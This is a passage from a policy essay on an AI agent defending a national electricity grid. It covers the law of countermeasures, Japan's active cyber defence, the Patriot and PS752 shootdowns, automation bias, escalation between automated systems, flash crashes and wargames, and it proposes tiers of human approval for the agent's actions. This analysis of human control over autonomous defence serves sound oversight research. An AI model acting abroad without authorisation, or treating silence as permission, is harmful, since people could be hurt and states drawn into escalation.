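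The law excuses a countermeasure only if B has already committed a wrong, not if A merely expects one. In the grid case, whether B has done so depends on whether planting dormant malware breaches A's sovereignty, which states dispute. If the agent hacked back, it would in effect commit A's government to one side of that dispute. A must also end the countermeasure once B has met its obligations, and the agent has no good way to tell when that has happened.

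Attribution is even harder to automate. A may direct a countermeasure only at the state responsible for the wrong, and the evidence for that usually takes months to collect. According to the Commission's commentary, a state acts at its own risk, and an honest mistake about the other state's conduct is no excuse. If a criminal gang had sent the commands through a rented server in a third country, A's agent would have broken into a computer in a state that had done nothing to A.

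Before acting, A should normally call on B to stop, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The Commission allows a state to skip the notice and the offer when it must act urgently to preserve its rights, and Britain has said it does not accept a duty to give notice before every covert cyber operation. These exceptions make sense when people use them occasionally, but an agent that responds within seconds would rely on them every time. A's diplomats could partly make up for this by formally demanding, early in the standoff, that B stop all intrusions into A's electricity network.

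Proportionality requires A to compare the countermeasure with the injury it has suffered. The agent can measure the injury to A's network fairly well, and that injury is small while the malware is dormant. It has much less information about the foreign server, which may also handle a clinic's appointments, and the agent might find this out only by disabling it. A countermeasure should also be reversible as far as possible, so cutting the server's connection for an hour is easier to defend than wiping its disks.

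A state that cannot show who was responsible may plead necessity instead, because that plea does not require attribution to a state. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. Like self-defence, the plea would fail if A could stop the commands by isolating its own substations.

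### MonsterMind and Japan's active cyber defence

In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would monitor internet traffic for patterns typical of foreign cyberattacks, block an attack as it arrived and counterattack without human involvement.

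Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so MonsterMind could retaliate against an innocent country. He also said it could find the patterns only by inspecting practically all traffic entering the United States. The NSA declined to comment. The allegation rests on Snowden's word and does not establish that the agency ever used the automatic reply.

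Published American policy on autonomous weapons did not address such a system. Haataja notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive excluded software for cyberspace operations. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, attribute the omission to a lack of time and a fear of complicating an already difficult subject.

Japan has since legalised hacking back under its domestic law, with officials in charge of each step. Two statutes passed in May 2025 let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, break into computers used for cyberattacks and neutralise the threat. The programme began on 1 October 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), officers may, for example, delete harmful programs once they detect signs of an attack.

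The police power applies when designated officers detect a suspected attack and must act at once to prevent serious harm, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025). On this account, the officers need not first show that a state was responsible, so the power resembles a plea of necessity more than a countermeasure. The military's powers cover sophisticated foreign attacks on government systems or critical infrastructure, and attacks on its own systems and those of US forces in Japan. Police act first, and the military's cyber unit joins on the prime minister's order when police need its expertise, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

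Operations against targets abroad need approval from several parts of the government under *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the operating guideline of Japan's National Security Council. The council of senior ministers first deliberates on a plan, typically for responding to a whole campaign of attacks by one group. The cabinet's cyber office then divides the work between the police and the military. Whoever carries out the operation must consult the foreign minister, seek approval from an independent oversight commission and notify the administrator of the targeted computer. If the prime minister orders the military to join the police, the cabinet must approve that order too. The council receives a report afterwards.

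A could copy the approval of a plan for a whole campaign. On the second day of the standoff, its ministers could agree on a plan against intrusions from B, and leave only the decision about a particular server for the night itself. Japan's emergency exception is less suitable. It lets officers act first and notify the commission afterwards if there is no time to ask, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. A human officer would presumably use this rarely, but an agent built to act within seconds could treat almost every intrusion as an emergency.

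Officials call the programme active defence, but TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior government figure who described it as going on the offensive first and likened it to the ability to strike enemy bases. A neighbour's government or military could reasonably take that comparison at face value.

Japan's programme also raises Snowden's concern about surveillance. TV Asahi reports worries that the government's collection of communications data will violate the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution guarantees. An expert witness on the bill, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, sees no compelling reason to think so, because the law requires automatic filtering and independent oversight. The powers to collect the data do not take effect until 23 November 2027, roughly 13 months after the power to neutralise threats, according to Recorded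 Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officials will have to find targets with less information, which is a reason to keep a person in charge of choosing them.

### The grid case under three statuses

The agent uses the "peace" column below whenever it has no valid conflict status. A named official can set the status to "disputed" without accusing B of anything, which should make it easier to sign than an order naming an enemy. "Conflict confirmed" means A's government has told the agent to apply the rules for an armed conflict. This status does not by itself permit any action abroad.

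A dispute over whether hostilities have begun is a reason to widen some of the agent's permissions and narrow others. It is a reason to let the agent isolate more substations, since waiting may do more harm, but to restrict tracing abroad, because B is more likely to mistake it for the start of an attack. A junior official might approve such tracing in a quiet month, but the defence minister should decide during the standoff.

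If A's government has confirmed a conflict, the agent may interrupt a foreign server by itself only when the defence minister's signed order lists the server and the server resumes sending commands while the order is valid. People have then already made the judgments that Haataja considers impossible to code, and the agent only has to recognise the renewed commands. Somebody else may have started relying on the server since the minister signed, so the agent should do nothing there that A cannot quickly reverse. Any tool it leaves on the server should erase itself when the order expires, a safeguard that Haataja also suggests.

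The agent doesn't need access to weapons, whatever the status of hostilities. The Phalanx gun fires at incoming missiles automatically, but its task is easier to define than the agent's. Destroying a missile doesn't disable a system that a clinic depends on, and the crew doesn't need to know who launched it.

At 2:10 a.m., nobody has set a status. The agent blocks the commands and wakes the night engineer. If the evidence passes the threshold for isolation, the agent also cuts off affected substations, up to its preset limit.

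| Response | Peace, or no valid status | Disputed | Conflict confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the commands and alert staff | Automatic | Automatic, with an alert to both ministries | Automatic, with an alert to both ministries |
| Block the commands | Automatic; expires after an hour unless an engineer renews it | Automatic until an engineer lifts it | Automatic until an engineer lifts it |
| Isolate substations | Automatic up to a small preset limit | Automatic up to a higher limit set by the energy minister | Automatic up to the minister's limit |
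| Isolate substations where this could cut power | An engineer approves | An engineer approves | An engineer approves |
| Delete the malware | An engineer approves, after the agent has copied it; automatic if it starts operating breakers | As in peace | As in peace |
| Set up decoys | Automatic from approved designs, which never imitate medical or relief organisations | As in peace | As in peace |
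| Trace the commands into foreign computers | A named intelligence official approves each entry | The defence minister approves each entry | A named officer approves each entry, under the minister's order |
| Disrupt the foreign server | Forbidden | Forbidden without a signed order; with one, a person approves each action | Forbidden without a signed order; with one, the agent may briefly interrupt a listed server that resumes sending commands |
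| Use physical force | No access to weapons | No access to weapons | No access to weapons |

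## Passing the decision to a person in time

Several responses available to A's agent need approval from an engineer or a minister. At 2:10 a.m. the engineer is alone with a screen full of alarms and the minister is asleep. Their approval protects A only if the decision reaches them while they can still affect the outcome.

Both need enough time to understand the situation and the authority to refuse as well as approve. They also need the agent's evidence and an account of what remains uncertain, not just a probability, and they need to know what the agent has already done and by when they must decide.

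A safe measure also has to keep the situation stable until a person decides. If nobody answers, A's agent should keep up the protection it has already started, but it should never treat silence as permission to do more.

### A time budget for the grid case

A can check whether a hand-over is realistic by adding up the steps. The times below are invented, and fairly generous to A.

| Step | Time allowed | Clock at the end |
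|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms that the commands are real, blocks them and calls the engineer | 5 seconds | 2:10:05 |
| The agent prepares its summary | 25 seconds | 2:10:30 |
| The engineer answers | 2 minutes | 2:12:30 |
| The engineer reads the summary and checks a separate instrument | 5 minutes | 2:17:30 |
| The engineer decides whether to isolate substations where this could cut power | 2.5 minutes | 2:20 |
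| Duty officials from both ministries join a call | 15 minutes | 2:35 |
| The intelligence service reports what it knows about the foreign server | 25 minutes | 3:00 |
| The defence minister and a second official decide on an active response | 30 minutes | 3:30 |

The time budget fails first at the substations whose isolation could cut power. The agent has blocked the commands, but the malware may have a timer or a second route to its operators, and it could open the breakers within a second. The agent may isolate a few other substations by itself, but the ones whose isolation could cut power stay exposed for about ten minutes, and a faster engineer would shorten that only slightly. It would be better for the engineer to approve some of these isolations at the start of each shift, after checking which lines and generators are working that night. The approval would lapse when the shift ends.

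Isolated substations run on their local controls, so A can probably wait until demand rises at about 5:30, and longer if it sends staff to operate them by hand. A delay of eighty minutes is therefore acceptable. The minister's problem is that evidence about who sent the commands may take days or months to arrive, and waking the minister earlier would not bring it sooner. At 3:30, the right decision is probably to leave the foreign server alone.

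The budget also assumes that everyone finishes on time, and six of its steps depend on people. If each of those steps has a 90% chance of being finished on time, independently of the others, all six will be on time on only 53% of nights. A should plan for slow answers and name a deputy for every role.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two aircraft from their own side.

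On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

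The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own, though the battery's crew launched the missile rather than the computer.

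Patriot crews trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence summary adds that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed it was a missile heading for them. Switching off the radar can defeat some anti-radiation missiles, but it would have left the troops they were protecting without cover against ballistic missiles. Because the crew had no low-risk way to wait, the minute they had to decide was much less useful than it sounds.

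The American investigation was less critical of the battery. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Nobody faced discipline. Both inquiries may be right about the crew, but the rules need changing if people who follow them shoot down a friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, whereas the British summary calls them fully trained. It adds that the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which must have made the next alert more believable.

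On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the human role differ. The AI Incident Database, which carries The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), summarises the case as a launch after approval to fire. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered only that the launchers be made ready, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would then fire. If Scharre is right, the crew thought the battery would not fire without a further decision from them. A's engineers could make the same mistake if the agent's screen does not show clearly which actions are waiting for approval and which will go ahead without it.

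The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries. With so many chances to misread a friendly aircraft, even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays and training as well as new software.

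### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Soleimani. It expected the United States to strike back but kept its civilian airspace open. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 with two missiles shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

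Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the unit's crew had moved their launcher and failed to reset its heading, so the system showed directions wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the unit. The operator tried to report the target, but his message never reached the command centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force had earlier said that the operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

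Military officers knew what the aircraft was, because air traffic controllers had cleared the flight with them before it started its engines. The operator's procedure was also sound. According to the Iranian report, an operator who could not reach the command centre was not allowed to fire. But the launcher could fire without an order, so the rule depended on a frightened man remembering it. A can avoid this weakness in software by building its agent so that it cannot send anything to a foreign server without a valid signed order.

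The claims about the misaligned launcher and the failed message come from Iran's investigation of its own conduct, and others doubted its account. In 2021 a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iranian officials had planned the shootdown and thought a misidentification was likely, but it considered the official explanation incomplete and blamed the authorities for recklessness, including their failure to close the airspace. A month earlier, an Ontario court had concluded that the missile launches were probably intentional, in a case that Iran did not defend.

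### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists call excessive trust in machine advice automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some worked with a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments, which were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students who had the aid followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

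If A's engineers behaved like those students, they would reject only about a third of the agent's mistaken recommendations. Experienced staff may do better, but they also work at 2 a.m. and have seen the agent get things right for months.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a much larger test for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The descriptions also varied in how competent they made the adviser sound.

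The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described. The participants were members of the public whose decisions put no lives at risk, so the experiment does not give an error rate for a missile crew. It does suggest that a short introductory course on AI could leave A's engineers with the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

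John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent many years working on Patriot, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then taking over suddenly. He says a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, an automatic one. A can counter this by having the engineer read the separate instrument and write down a view before seeing the agent's conclusion. This takes perhaps a minute of the available time and is probably worth it. A also needs to reward reasonable refusals even when they turn out to be wrong, because an engineer who expects blame for overruling the agent will rarely do it.

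### When nobody can reach command

The Tornado and PS752 cases both involved units with poor links to their commanders. A designer can decide in advance whether a system that loses contact will do less or be allowed to do more.

Pentagon policy has mostly favoured limiting what a weapon does without an operator's input. The 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that wording and relies on a broader rule that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

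Getting a person's decision requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how this problem affected LOCAAS, a small American flying weapon designed to find missile launchers by itself within an area of 62 square miles. LOCAAS passed its tests, but defence officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and new weaknesses. The military never fielded the weapon.

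Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is the best-known system that may do more. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 to ensure that the country could retaliate if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on it, and from the researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed insiders.

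By their accounts, the Soviet leadership first had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for two further conditions: the loss of contact with the General Staff and signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both occurred, the crew could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it. Outsiders do not know how free the crew was to refuse, or how Russia has changed the system since. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

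Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint, arguing that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait when a warning might be false. That argument has some force for nuclear weapons, because weapons that could not be launched without a country's leaders would invite an attack on those leaders. It has very little force for A's electricity network. A does not need its agent to deter anyone, and lost contact is far more likely to come from a failed cable than from the destruction of the government. Even Perimeter required evidence of explosions in addition to lost contact.

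If A's agent loses its link to the ministries, it should follow the restrictive rules that apply when it has no valid conflict status. Permission to act abroad should lapse as soon as the agent can no longer check whether the minister has withdrawn it, even if the order has not expired.

### Policy at the end of 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier version either.

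The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. An operator must still be able to stop such a system before it does unacceptable damage. The weapons that leave people the least time are therefore exempt from the most demanding review. This is defensible for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but less so where airliners or friendly aircraft are also flying.

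The 2023 text still excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An American version of A's agent would therefore fall outside the directive, even if it disabled a foreign server.

The 2023 text may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the update was still pending in late July. Anyone who designs to the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, not just the drone or missile it directs.

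Congress may add its own requirements. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require ways for operators to intervene, a fail-safe switch to manual control and records of how a system chose its targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would be especially valuable because shootdowns are too rare for designers to learn much from them.

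The most specific public account for network defence comes from Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command, who said in October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The teams of agents check in with human teams every day.

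A daily meeting helps people notice when an agent has drifted, but it cannot stop a bad action that takes a second. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics officer six months. Nobody can check that much work line by line as fast as the agent produces it, so the board's decisions about what to delegate probably matter more than daily supervision.

The United States and China also reached some understanding when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would forbid a military agent to block a single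 hostile connection by itself, while the second would permit nearly everything in the grid case unless A and B agreed that breaking into a server was a major operation. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Without a published text from the governments, A's engineers could not turn the understanding into a rule.

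### Whether a person who cannot keep up is a check at all

Some critics argue that human approval of fast systems is only nominal. The Patriot and Tehran cases support them. An operator with less than a minute, one display and no word from headquarters can add little to the machine's assessment. Approval may even do harm by supplying someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over PS752 and gave the longest term to the commander of the missile unit.

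The CNAS paper goes further and expects better automation to prevent many mistakes. It cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, and notes that people made most of those errors. It also suggests that better software might have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. That is plausible, since the cruiser's crew misread accurate data. In the Patriot case, however, the display was wrong and the crew read it correctly, so more automation of the same kind would have fired sooner.

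These cases are stronger evidence against asking people for approval under extreme time pressure than against relying on people at all. When Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, he had a few minutes, other observers to consult and his own idea of what an attack would look like. A's engineer can have the same advantages if the agent's first measures hold.

The argument that people cannot keep up is a good reason to leave blocking automatic, with a quick way to undo mistakes. It is also a reason to keep requiring a minister's order for an active response, because the agent should not carry out a strike that nobody has had time to understand. Under this rule, A will sometimes suffer a blackout that a faster response might have prevented.

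The number of requests matters as well as the speed. Under the time allowance above, one engineer needs seven and a half minutes to read, check and decide each case, and so can handle about eight an hour. An attacker could send eighty in that time, and the agent must then keep its safe measures in place and let the requests wait, because an engineer who approves eighty in an hour has not examined any of them properly.

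## When two automated systems respond to each other

B probably has its own automated defences, and A's engineers have never seen how they behave. The American lawyer Ashley Deeks has imagined how two such systems could fight even though neither state gave its system a rule to start a fight. Two states, which she also calls A and B, send out armed, uncrewed underwater vehicles. Both states tested their vehicles in conditions they thought realistic, but neither expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed system. The vehicles meet just outside A's territorial sea, and four steps later B's vehicles have sunk A's.

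| Step | Rule behind it | A change that would stop the chain | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's vehicles approach and use active sonar, which sends out sound and picks up the echo | Find out what weapons an unknown vehicle carries | Keep away and only listen | A learns less about B's vehicles |
| B's vehicles jam the sonar | Jam any adversary's active sonar | Leave the area | B gives up its position |
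| A's vehicles fire warning shots near the source of the jamming | Treat jamming as hostile | Switch off the sonar, withdraw and report | B's jamming succeeds |
| B's vehicles fire missiles | Defend against anything that shoots towards them | Retreat from a shot that misses | B may lose a vehicle |

Each step depends on the one before, so any one of these changes would have stopped the sequence. Two of the four rules are A's, so A could have saved its vehicles by changing either of them, without any agreement with B.

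A's warning shots are the easiest step to criticise. Jamming blinds a sensor but breaks nothing, and Deeks doubts that it was reasonable for A to respond with gunfire before trying a milder warning. A warning shot is also meant for a person to interpret. The US Navy does not count one as a use of force, but B's vehicles could not distinguish a shot meant to miss from one that missed by accident. B's last rule is flawed because it gives a machine the same right of self-defence as a ship's captain, even though nobody is aboard to be killed.

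Deeks invented the encounter, and careful engineers might have spotted this chain. But they would have had to guess B's rules, and preventing this chain would not prevent others. Deeks thinks states can now foresee such encounters well enough that they would struggle to excuse one as an event beyond their control.

### When replies grow and when they die away

Between the world wars, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, a state arms faster if its rival has more arms or if it holds old grievances, and more slowly as the cost of its own arms rises. A simpler version, with replies in place of arms, shows when an exchange between two automated systems keeps escalating.

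Let *x* be the strength of a hostile act, *k* the fraction of it that the other side returns, and *e* the proportion by which that side overestimates what it suffered. After *n* replies the strength is:

*x* × [*k* × (1 + *e*)]ⁿ

Suppose each side replies with 0.9 times the force it perceives, and perceives that force correctly. An exchange that begins with an act of strength 100 falls to about 35 after ten replies and 12 after twenty. Now suppose each side also overestimates the force of the other's acts by 25%. Both systems are still designed to hit back less hard than they were hit, but each reply is now 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times as strong as the last, so the exchange grows to about 325 after ten replies and 1,055 after twenty.

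At a reply ratio of 0.9, an overestimate of just over 11% is enough to make the exchange grow instead of shrink. A's agent could easily overestimate by that much, since it has to guess the purpose of whatever it finds.

A can keep the exchange from escalating on its own, because the exchange shrinks as long as the product of the two sides' factors is below 1. If B's factor is 1.125, A's must be below 0.89. To allow for A's own 25% overestimate, its engineers would have to set the reply ratio below 0.71. They can't calculate this limit without knowing B's factor, which they don't, and that is a reason to choose a much lower ratio or to forbid automatic replies.

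Automation can leave all of these numbers unchanged and still reduce the time people have to notice what is happening. Twenty replies take twenty seconds at one a second, compared with nearly three weeks at one a day, which gives ministers time to read the newspapers and telephone each other.

Richardson's grievance term matters in a standoff. If each side replies with 0.9 times the force of the other's last action, plus 10 units of suspicion regardless of what the other did, an exchange that starts at 100 stays at 100 indefinitely. Two accurate and moderate systems could then keep harassing each other until someone switched one of them off.

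The model leaves out most of what makes escalation dangerous. It puts every hostile act on one scale, whereas Deeks's vehicles jumped from noise to bullets to missiles. It doesn't allow for a side running out of targets, giving in or deciding that it has made its point. Real misjudgments vary in size, and a system sometimes underestimates an attack. The model also omits third countries. The formula is useful for showing that modest rules can combine badly, but not for predicting a war.

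### The flash crash of 2010

In one recorded case, automated systems in financial markets drove each other to an outcome their owners did not want. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

According to the regulators' report, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Its designers apparently took heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for about nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. This raised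 the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the traders' computers mostly traded contracts back and forth with each other.

By 2:45 p.m., buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. The exchange reopened with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price soon began to recover.

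The pause did not cover individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June regulators approved circuit breakers for single shares, which required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

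Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the contract that day and on the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' computers kept to their usual pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The large, badly designed selling program therefore seems at least as important as the fast traders, though *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls those traders the main drivers of the crash. CNAS (2021) raises a similar concern about weapons, that even AI systems that work properly could endanger stability if combat outpaces human control.

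### Why war has no circuit breaker

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done most to popularise the term "flash war". He warned in CNAS (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that markets have, and told 80,000 Hours that in war there is "no rough way to call timeout". He also thinks competition will push armed forces towards faster systems even if they would rather keep people in charge, because a rival may make bad decisions but make them quickly.

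These systems resemble automated trading systems in one respect. Each reacts to the effects of the others' actions faster than a person can follow, and rules that make sense individually can do harm in combination.

Most of the differences make war worse. The exchange can stop every trader at once, including those who would profit from continuing, but no authority can stop both A and B. Traders also see the same measure of trouble, the price, at the same moment, while A and B would disagree about what had happened on the grid and how serious it was. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May, but no one can undo a missile strike. Prices recovered because investors who had not panicked still valued the shares, and nothing comparable would restore the situation between two navies after they had exchanged fire.

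A trader who stops selling during a crash may go bankrupt while competitors escape, so a firm has little reason to pause alone. A's agent has more reason to hold back, because it loses much less by not attacking a foreign server, provided that it can still isolate A's substations. Scharre's comparison is therefore more worrying for missiles and drone swarms, which can be destroyed while they wait, than for a defence agent.

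The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would require every military AI system to carry a circuit breaker, as a substitute for a referee. The breaker would trip if an "escalation metric", which might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon, rose too fast. Offensive action would then pause or shrink on all sides while sensors kept working, much as traders could still change their orders during the five-second pause in Chicago. The plan's proponents, who include a serving battalion commander and a former bond trader, concede that an aggressor could take what it wanted while staying under the limit. They accept some short-term defeats in order to avoid a larger war.

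A country that expects to be the victim is unlikely to accept that trade-off. Each side would also have to let the other inspect its software, or trust that the other's breaker would still be installed when needed. A count of soldiers and fronts would detect nothing in the grid case. Without a treaty, A could still give its own agent a breaker that could start working the next day.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

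*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, ran to explore how AI might alter a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these choices to signal resolve.

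The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves in the wargame. During exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then blockaded Japan on the advice of its AI, which sent one destroyer to close one port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When its opponents sent aircraft and ships to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

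RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves suggest that two other causes, neither of which requires speed, were at least as important. A machine chose a blockade that its opponents could not interpret, and players on the Chinese side apparently thought that destroying uncrewed vehicles would have few consequences.

In the game, China left many decisions to machines but put people in its submarine, while Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and sent machines forward. RAND judged the second arrangement less likely to escalate, since people can hesitate and the loss of a machine creates less pressure for revenge, but it let China set the pace. A's grid has the riskier arrangement, because software makes the first decisions and patients and householders would suffer from a mistake.

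This evidence comes from one game, and RAND called the report exploratory and recommended further games. No armed force had fielded thinking machines on that scale, so the outcome partly reflects what the participants imagined such machines would do. A different group might have ignored the single destroyer.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argued that claims about flash wars had rested on literature reviews and illustrative games, and tried to improve on these with an experiment. In 2023, CSIS presented 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, with a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. It randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that it told only one group how far the rival had adopted AI. In the opening round, the two groups' choices of diplomatic, economic and military responses showed no statistically significant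 difference. CSIS also argued that better information from AI might calm a crisis.

CSIS's criticism of earlier work is fair, but 29 players are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. More importantly, the experiment did not put two automated systems against each other. CSIS scripted the rival's moves and people chose every response, so the result is evidence about whether knowing of a rival's AI frightens experienced officials. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, shares some of CSIS's scepticism and complains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) of "a great deal of hype" about how military AI will transform deterrence. In September 2026, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* still answered the question in its title with "We Don't Know." That study used AI players, and games with language models raise problems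 of their own.

### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

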